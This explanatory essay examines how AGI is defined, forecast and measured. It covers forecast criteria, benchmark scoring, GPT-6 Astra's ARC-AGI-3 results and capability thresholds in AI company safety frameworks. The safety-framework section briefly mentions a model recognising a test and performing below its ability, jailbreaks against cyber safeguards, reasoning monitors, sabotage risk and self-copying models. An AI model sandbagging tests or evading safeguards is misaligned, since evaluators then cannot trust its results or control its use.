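A question that requires every condition resolves on the date of the last one, so what counts is the longest wait and not the average wait. Suppose that four conditions are independent, that each takes two years on average, and that the waits follow an exponential distribution. This means that a condition still unmet today is as likely to fall in the coming month as it was in any earlier month. With four outstanding, the first falls after 2/4 of a year on average. Three remain, and the next takes 2/3 of a year. The third takes 2/2, and the last takes the full two years:

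expected wait = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 4.2 years

Each condition has a 63 percent chance of being met within two years, so the chance that all four are is 0.63^4, or about 16 percent. A forecaster who expects each condition to take about two years, and so gives the same answer for the whole question, makes a large mistake.

The expected wait for all four conditions to be met is shorter if they tend to be met together. If a single breakthrough were certain to meet all four at once, the expected wait would be two years. If the chance of such a breakthrough were even, and the waits were otherwise independent, it would be about 3.1 years. The older view that AI would progress from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human implied a strong correlation between the conditions. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, the AI policy researcher Toner argues that abilities have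 turned out so uneven that years may separate the dates on which a system meets different definitions of AGI. This unevenness also lengthens the wait for a system to meet every condition in a single definition.

It also makes the forecast depend heavily on whichever item AI meets last. If Mollick's tally is right, the forecast for weakly general AI is now mostly a forecast about one video game from the 1980s, which nobody chose as the essence of general intelligence.

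### Pass marks

One remedy is to let a system fail a few items. Gary Marcus, the critic of the Sanders–Casar bill, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did this in a public bet. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide.

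With the same two-year waits as before, meeting all ten conditions would take 5.9 years on average. Meeting any eight takes

2 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/3) ≈ 2.9 years,

because nobody has to wait for the two slowest. The longer list is therefore quicker to satisfy than Metaculus's list of four. The bet also refers to "AI systems" in the plural and so seems to allow different systems to do different tasks, which the unified clause forbids.

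A capable professional might do most of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, or turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three are much harder: writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. A reader commented under the bet that these go well beyond AGI. An AI can pass without doing all three, but even if it can do the other seven tasks, it still needs one of them.

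At these odds, Brundage needs a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17 percent. That figure is now nearly two years old, and it is as useful for judging the odds Brundage accepted as for judging AI.

### Percentages instead of tests

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than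 five times as much as the human labour. The definition contains no named tests.

This definition is much closer to what people usually mean by AGI than a list that includes an Atari game, and no single item can delay a positive answer for a trivial reason. But nobody could check whether a system meets it, so the institute asks for the chance that more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The panel's opinion therefore settles the forecast, and the panel could agree years after such a system is built, or before one exists.

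Requiring AI to master "every" such occupation also sets a very high bar. Suppose there were 300 of them, and AI mastered each after an independent, exponentially distributed wait averaging two years. Covering all of them would take 12.6 years on average, while covering 95 percent would take 5.9. Real occupations overlap a great deal, so the true gap would be smaller. Even so, a few difficult professions could keep LEAP's definition of AGI from being met long after AI had transformed the rest of the economy.

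The AI Forecasting Dictionary, a 2019 attempt to give forecasters a shared vocabulary, treated numbers like these as adjustable parameters. Parallel Forecast's *Open Problems* takes a definition of "high-level machine intelligence" from the funder Open Philanthropy: a computer outperforms the median employee in 95 percent of occupations, after at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the employee's cost. It proposes writing this as HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), so that anyone who wants a stricter version can change a number and everybody can see which one changed. The choice of cost multiple matters a lot. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, this version allows a machine that costs up to $1 billion a year, while LEAP's multiple of five allows up to $500,000.

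The dictionary would also have given each definition a version number. This would have been useful for the Metaculus questions, whose wording changed while people were forecasting. One suggestion was to number the senses of "AGI" as AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and so on. This would prevent ambiguity as long as people quoted the number, which newspapers probably wouldn't do.

### "AGI 2027."

Benaich's State of AI Report ends with forecasts for the coming year, which are graded in the next edition. Eight of the nine forecasts in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) describe events, such as a US state requiring businesses to accept cancellations from customers' AI agents. The ninth is only the phrase "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI.

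The previous edition did explain the term, but gave no test for it. *2025年人工智能现状报告* (Benaich, 2025), a Chinese repost of that edition, noted that AGI had no agreed definition and used it for machines that "could match" humans. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay, concludes that nobody can grade the forecast. Lee contrasts it with a 2025 forecast that AI agents would handle more than 5 percent of a major retailer's online sales, which could be graded because it set a threshold. Agents did start shopping, but nobody could show that they had reached 5 percent, so the report recorded a miss.

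Lee also offers a defence of leaving AGI undefined. A strict definition pushes AGI decades away and a loose one means it has already arrived, so choosing a definition nearly fixes the answer, and leaving the term open might be the honest course. That would be a fair reason not to make the forecast, but Benaich has made it, so somebody will have to choose a definition in 2027, knowing which choice makes the report look good. The report's record is respectable, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, but its grading can be lenient. For example, it predicted that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, later broadened this to "acquires or builds", and counted a hit.

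### How far the date moves

Forecasts made in 2026 put the arrival of "AGI", or something like it, anywhere from 2027 to 2050. They come from different people and use different definitions, so the definitions can't explain the whole spread.

| What has to happen | Who forecast it | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's weakly general AI | Metaculus, October | September 2027 |
| Metaculus's general AI | Metaculus, October | November 2030 |
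| AI that can replace an AI company's human coders | Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, April | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | LEAP experts and superforecasters, April–May | 2030 and 2028 |
| LEAP's AGI, if it comes before 2100 | LEAP experts and superforecasters, April–May | 2050 and 2047 |

LEAP offers the cleanest comparison because it asked the same panel both questions in the same survey. The experts' date for AGI was 20 years later than their date for day-long software tasks, and the superforecasters' was 19 years later. On each question, the two groups differed by only two or three years. The public differed more, giving 2037 for the software tasks. Plenty of people would call a machine that does a day's skilled work on its own something close to AGI, though nobody defines AGI as an eight-hour time horizon.

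A large 2023 survey of AI researchers found that forecasts depended heavily on how the milestone was described. It randomly assigned some researchers to estimate when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others to estimate when every occupation would be fully automatable. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two milestones sound nearly identical.

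It is harder to tell how much of the 20-year gap between Metaculus's date for general AI and LEAP's date for AGI comes from their definitions. Some of it surely does, since LEAP requires superiority in every office profession at a reasonable price, while Metaculus requires four demonstrations. The 20 years also understate the gap, because LEAP's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, interpolating between the published figures gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by about 2057.

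But some of it is probably due to the panel, which underestimated progress on software and may well be underestimating progress toward AGI too. LEAP's experts expected the best 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. By November, GPT-6 Astra had a 50 percent horizon of about a working week. If the ratio between its two horizons is the same as GPT-5's, its 80 percent horizon is already around seven hours, close to what the experts expected for 2030.

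A median also doesn't show how much the panelists disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the variation in forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Headlines and fine print

Headlines that quote dates for "AGI" vary in whether they include the criteria, though a common complaint is that they leave them out. Blockchain.News put both "Weakly General AI" and the missing Atari game in its headline. The Forecasting Research Institute printed its definition directly under a heading stating that most experts expect AGI before 2100.

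More often, the criteria change from one use to the next. A footnote to the institute's article defines AGI as AI that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is stricter than the 90th percentile and doesn't mention cost. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* took its date from Metaculus but made the result depend on whether industry experts agreed. Metaculus once defined "an artificial general intelligence" by the four easier conditions and now defines only "an AI system", but it still runs questions with titles such as "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?"

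An early LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would eventually pick each of three scenarios for 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticised the institute for reporting the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The two can differ widely. If everyone is sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose the fast scenario, that scenario has almost no chance of winning a majority. The institute accepted the point and changed its wording, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

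Some forecasters clearly read the resolution criteria. A trader in the Manifold market on weak AGI bet 500 in play money on "no", "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements". The user whybyfire thought that the question had been answered "in spirit" since 2020 and that those same two requirements were keeping it open. But these people cared enough to write about the criteria, and nobody knows what share of Metaculus's 1,800 forecasters they represent. The three-year gap between the two Metaculus medians isn't evidence that forecasters read the criteria, since the titles alone would lead anyone to expect "general" AI after "weakly general" AI.

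If the reply is true, it strengthens the complaint. Forecasters who follow the criteria closely are estimating when someone will publicly report that an AI system has got through 24 rooms of an old video game, or that a robot has assembled a model Ferrari. Newspaper readers take the number to mean roughly when forecasters think AGI will come, and it would be closer to that if forecasters ignored the criteria.

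## What benchmark scores show about general intelligence

A forecast question depends only on whether a system passes or fails each of its tests. Developers and researchers more often publish scores, which people on both sides of the argument about AGI cite. The meaning of a score such as 57 percent depends on a series of choices by the people who built and ran the test, so it can be less informative than it looks.

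### From concept to score

| Choice | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | The test omits part of the concept | A test of general intelligence never checks whether the system remembers last week |
| Tasks | The questions aren't typical of the domain | An exam taken without calculators uses convenient numbers, so a good result doesn't predict success with awkward ones |
| Scoring rule | It rewards or punishes something else | An exact-match rule rejects a right answer in the wrong format |
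| Test conditions | The set-up helps or hinders the system | The testing software deletes the model's reasoning after every move |
| Aggregation | The total hides a failure | A zero for memory disappears into a respectable average |
| Claim | It goes further than the test did | Success on school arithmetic becomes proof of logical reasoning |

Being careful at a later stage doesn't fix an earlier mistake. For example, adding ten thousand arithmetic questions to a benchmark would make it measure arithmetic more precisely but wouldn't provide any more information about logic.

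Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how carefully researchers make these choices. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model cut these to 522. Then 29 experts selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered the same questions about each.

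About 78 percent of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five papers had an uncontested definition. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, and 53 percent gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. To see why this matters, suppose two models each answer 200 questions, and one gets 80 percent right and the other 84. If their results are independent, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far luck alone would typically move it) is

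√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. Two equally good models would differ by four points or more about 30 percent of the time. A leaderboard would still put one above the other.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Researchers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose questions that represent the whole domain. They should explain the limits of any data they reuse, and check whether models have already seen the questions in training. They should use statistics to compare models, study models' errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the phenomenon.

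The percentages are approximate because agreement was only moderate when a second reviewer independently assessed 46 of the papers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Its advice is sensible, but a benchmark of general intelligence could meet all eight recommendations and still be based on a definition that half the field rejects.

### Performance and generality

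Morris and colleagues, who also proposed the autonomy scale, rate a system's ability by its performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
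| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for writing English is adults who are fluent and literate in it. A system counts as general at a given level if it performs at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

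The levels cover several uses of "AGI", so people who disagree about whether it has arrived may have different levels in mind. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, which is true if "AGI" means "Emerging AGI". OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, is closer to "Exceptional AGI".

But nobody can yet use the levels to settle the matter, because Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark. They thought a wider range of people should help choose the tasks, and they left open how many tasks a system must pass. They define the levels by performance on "most" tasks, but when they discuss testing, they expect the pass mark to be "a very high percentage". A model that matched the median skilled adult on 60 percent of tasks, and an unskilled person on the rest, would be Competent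 by the first standard and Emerging by the second.

### Ten domains with equal weights

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) do choose the tasks and the weights. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To decide what that includes, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities tend to go together in people's test results. They take ten broad abilities from the theory and weight each at 10 percent.

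| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total, in percent** | **27** | **57** |

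The separate domain scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. That is also a reason to be careful with the theory, because its ten domains come from patterns in human abilities, and nobody has shown that a machine's abilities divide up the same way.

Weighting the domains equally gives some of the skills inside them odd weights. Planning counts for 1 percent of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. The top score is also stricter than the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. A system could therefore match a typical graduate and still fall short of their "AGI".

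### How the choice of average changes the ranking

GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every domain, so its overall score is at least as high under any set of weights. When each of two models is stronger in some domains, their ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose a hypothetical model scored 50 percent in all ten domains. With equal weights, GPT-5 would rank above it, with 57 percent to its 50.

Now suppose an evaluator thinks memory matters more, and gives the three memory domains 20 percent each. The other seven share the remaining 40 percent. GPT-5 averages 26.7 percent on memory and 70 percent on the rest, so its score is

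0.6 × 26.7 + 0.4 × 70 = 44.

The rival still has 50, because its score is the same in every domain, and it now wins.

The type of average matters too. An arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

A single zero makes the whole result zero.

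| Method | GPT-5 | Even rival |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 57 | 50 |
| Arithmetic mean, extra weight on memory | 44 | 50 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0 | 50 |
| Geometric mean, if GPT-5 had 10 percent for memory storage | 49 | 50 |

The last row shows that the reversal doesn't depend entirely on the zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for stricter averages of this kind because a system that fails completely at something essential isn't general. Fourati's geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16 percent rather than zero because the calculation replaces GPT-5's zero for memory with a millionth of the full score. Using a thousandth instead would roughly double the result, to a little over 30 percent, although GPT-5's memory would be no better.

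Fourati's preferred measure averages the results over a range of means, from lenient to strict, and GPT-5 scores 24 percent on it. Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two tests can be close even if the tests measure different things, especially when one percentage depends on how the evaluator chose to average.

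The better way to choose between the means is to ask whether one ability can substitute for another. A model that keeps good enough notes may not need to store memories the way people do. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and doubt that they can support tasks lasting weeks. They also warn that a model that scored 90 percent overall but couldn't store memories would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

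### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, its president, called the release the start of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the release, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia posted that "AGI has arrived". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

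In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether machines are intelligent with a test that someone could run. He also agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

Huang had used a definition of AGI in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang thought AI had already reached that point, and that he noted Fridman "didn't say forever". That test is easy to check but narrow, and investors' excitement can temporarily make a company worth $1 billion. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang's September post didn't mention the test. Huang said in the post that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips,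 and Gary Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly had one, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make his claim false.

The AGI Society tried to supply the missing tests by assessing Astra against proposals going back to Turing's 1950 imitation game. These include the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain from its design, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The assessment relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and the Lovelace Test. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

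Astra's published scores also vary widely. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Someone could easily argue that Astra has general intelligence, or that it doesn't, by choosing which score to cite. The two percentages aren't on a common scale, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better Astra is at mathematics.

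Both sides also used evidence from models other than Astra. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. On the sceptical side, Roytburg quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who spent three hours supervising GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, as it moved some playlists from iTunes to Spotify.

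Even complete evidence about Astra wouldn't produce one verdict on whether it is AGI, because definitions of AGI measure different things. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five kinds of definition checked, only those based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels, psychological domains and learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions gave no answer without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and did it before Astra existed, so the individual verdicts may have changed.

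### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The most disputed number in September came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of learning efficiency and the third in a series that François Chollet began. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The system being tested plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

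The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed that level. The baseline excludes people who gave up, so it is better than a typical player's performance. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

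ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scores of 0.43 percent and 0.18 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes models' low scores partly to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

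ARC Prize tested Astra on games that aren't public, using two harnesses. In the standard one, Astra could choose which notes to carry forward. The other also preserved Astra's reasoning and summarised long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
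| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are the best results from each column and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap between the columns is 36 points. Astra did almost equally well at every setting when its reasoning was preserved, which suggests that the games were well within its ability. In the standard harness, it probably struggled to work out which parts of its reasoning to write down before it lost the rest.

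Astra's score of 62.7 percent is the one to compare with other models' scores, such as GPT-5.5's 0.43 percent, because all the models get the same minimal software. Comparing GPT-5.5's score with Astra's 99.9 percent would credit the model with an improvement that came partly from the settings. The 62.7 percent score also shows how well Astra manages when it has to organise its own memory, which is how ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games.

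Astra scored 99.9 percent with the memory features OpenAI built for it. This is the better figure for comparing Astra with people, who could also remember their reasoning between moves. At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9 percent score. The Next Web objects to this score in the title of its article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, but the 62.7 percent score also came from a harness, because every test needs some software to run the model. Preserved reasoning cannot explain the whole result either, since GPT-5.6 Sol had it in July and scored only 38.3 percent on the public games.

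It is unclear how well the higher score predicts performance outside the games. Summarising old material may be enough for a puzzle but not for a job in which a worker learns from colleagues over several months. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Moving goalposts

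To people who think AGI has arrived, that caution can look like an excuse, because after AI passes a test, someone says the test never proved anything. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, says researchers revised the distinction between humans and machines after AI succeeded at chess, Go and conversation. Musser adds that the leading companies now tend to do the opposite and try to erase the distinction.

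Critics reply that when a system passes a test, this can show that the test is a poor measure of general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. Chess was one such poor measure. A person who plays brilliantly can also hold a conversation and learn to cook, but Deep Blue could do neither, so dropping chess as a sign of general intelligence corrected a mistake.

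One way to tell whether an objection to a benchmark score is a correction or an excuse is to check whether it was made before the score. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so that caution was not a response to Astra. It had also expected AI to keep needing more actions than people. Astra's results contradicted this, and ARC Prize accepted that Astra had surpassed human efficiency by its measure. Changing the baseline after seeing those results would have been an excuse.

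Objecting to a test before the results are in isn't enough, because a determined sceptic can do that for every test. The sceptic also has to identify something the test was supposed to predict and the system can't do. This follows Cronbach and Meehl's idea of checking a measure against other results it should be related to. To check an objection to ARC-AGI-3, researchers could give Astra and untrained people the same unfamiliar office software, let both keep their memories, and compare how quickly they learn. If Astra fell far behind, ARC-AGI-3's games would be a poor proxy for learning in general. If it kept up across many such tasks, a critic who still dismissed the games would need a different argument.

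Some critics disagree about the concept of general intelligence rather than the test. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading than a person does, whereas today's models are trained on most of the internet. Astra's efficiency in a game doesn't address his objection, because it is measured in moves and doesn't account for training. Morris and colleagues would reject Bach's condition because they think AGI should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, and no benchmark score can settle that disagreement.

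If the concept is human-level intelligence, ordinary people should also be able to pass any replacement test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of breaking this rule. Marcus co-wrote the ten-domain definition, but answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks in the bet with Miles Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The charge is partly right, because almost no well-educated adult could do the hardest of those tasks. But the bet was public by January 2025, nine months before the ten-domain definition, so Marcus didn't devise it in response to Astra. Marcus also committed in advance to a result that would count as losing, which Huang did not do in the post.

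Chollet defines AGI by a procedure that includes creating new tests, so replacing ARC-AGI-3 is fair as long as the next benchmark is still easy for humans. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Most people can't build better AI, so an AI that failed a test of recursive self-improvement could still have every ability an ordinary person has.

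## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Companies that might create an AI that builds better AI have to decide beforehand what they would do about it, whether or not it would count as AGI. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds for automated AI research, for help with biological and chemical weapons and, at some companies, for cyber attacks. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, whereas a compute threshold is only a number of operations. The company that built the model usually decides whether it has reached a capability threshold.

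### Three companies' wording

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Framework | AI research | Cyber attack | Words that need judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration" | No threshold | "dramatic", "plausible", "substantially" |
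| OpenAI, High level | As useful as giving every researcher a "highly performant" mid-career engineer as an assistant | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | "highly", "reasonably" |
| OpenAI, Critical level | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | "superhuman", "many", "hardened", "novel" |
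| Google DeepMind | AI progress is "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, or a model could automate any Google team working on AI at comparable cost | Gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm at a severe scale | "substantially", "sufficient", "severe" |

According to The Decoder, OpenAI requires a model at the High level to have safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level to have them during development too.

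The thresholds for weapons depend on similar words. Anthropic's applies to AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and OpenAI's applies to AI that can give novices "meaningful" help. Suppose tests showed that a model raised a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1 percent to 2 percent. More data wouldn't settle whether that increase is significant. One expert could call it significant because the chance doubled, and another could call it negligible because 98 novices in 100 would still fail.

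For AI research, Anthropic and OpenAI partly replace the adjectives with numbers. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the rate of progress. In its example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the "effective" scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so the scale grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold. OpenAI's Critical level fits five years into one, which on the same assumptions would be 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. A company that doubled its pace because of AI could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind uses the word "substantial" without a number, so someone there would have to judge whether a doubling qualified.

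Anthropic's usage policy and the framework differ more on cyber attacks. A customer who used Claude to break into a power company would violate the policy, but a Claude model's ability to help with the break-in would not cross any threshold in the framework.

### From wording to a decision

To apply a capability threshold to a real model, a company starts with a threat model, an account of how the ability would lead to harm. Anthropic is concerned that automated research could make AI advance so fast that every other threat in its framework would develop very quickly. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

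Evaluators then choose tests to represent the threat. A test result applies only to the model as tested, and the model may improve with more training or better tools. To allow for this, a company can set a warning score below the capability threshold. Google DeepMind calls this score an alert threshold, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the one for cyber attack in 2025. The company judged that the model had not reached the capability threshold but that a successor might within months.

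Anthropic's original 2023 framework called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that buffer lasts about ten months, or about five if the pace of progress doubles. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed.

Experts then have to interpret the test results. A forum post by wunan quotes a critic of one of the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. The model scored near the maximum on all the tests of AI research ability, and its heaviest users reported a median doubling of their output. The critic thought the card offered very little evidence against imminent dramatic acceleration, but also suspected that the users were overestimating. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support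 the report's conclusion. It particularly criticised the staff survey for its sample size and framing, and because earlier research had shown how badly people answer such questions.

Anthropic's chief executive and its "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve each risk report and decide what the company will do. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must also approve only if the case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk relatively small. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

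### Below the threshold, or not shown to be above it

If a model fails a hacking test 20 times in 20 attempts, that is only weak evidence that it is below the capability threshold. A model that succeeds 14 percent of the time would also fail 20 times in a row in about one of every 20 such experiments, and an attacker using it would get in about once every seven tries. The testers may also have given the model poor tools, or the model may have recognised the test and performed below its ability.

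A framework therefore has to specify what happens when it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2025, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so unclear evidence was a reason to strengthen the safeguards. Under the current version, the AI research threshold is met "if we determine" that it is, so it remains unmet if the evidence is unclear and the company makes no determination.

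In February 2026, shortly before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower of its two AI research thresholds. It conceded that ruling out that the model had reached this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. That was a sensible way to handle the doubt, because the report was useful whether or not Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold.

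In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out" the Critical level for cyber attack. It had not yet concluded that Astra had reached that level. By September, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past Astra's refusals, OpenAI also relied on other safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

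### How Anthropic's threshold changed

| Version | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | None, though there was one for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own |
| October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" |
| March 2025 | Separate thresholds for fully automating entry-level research and for dramatically accelerating progress |
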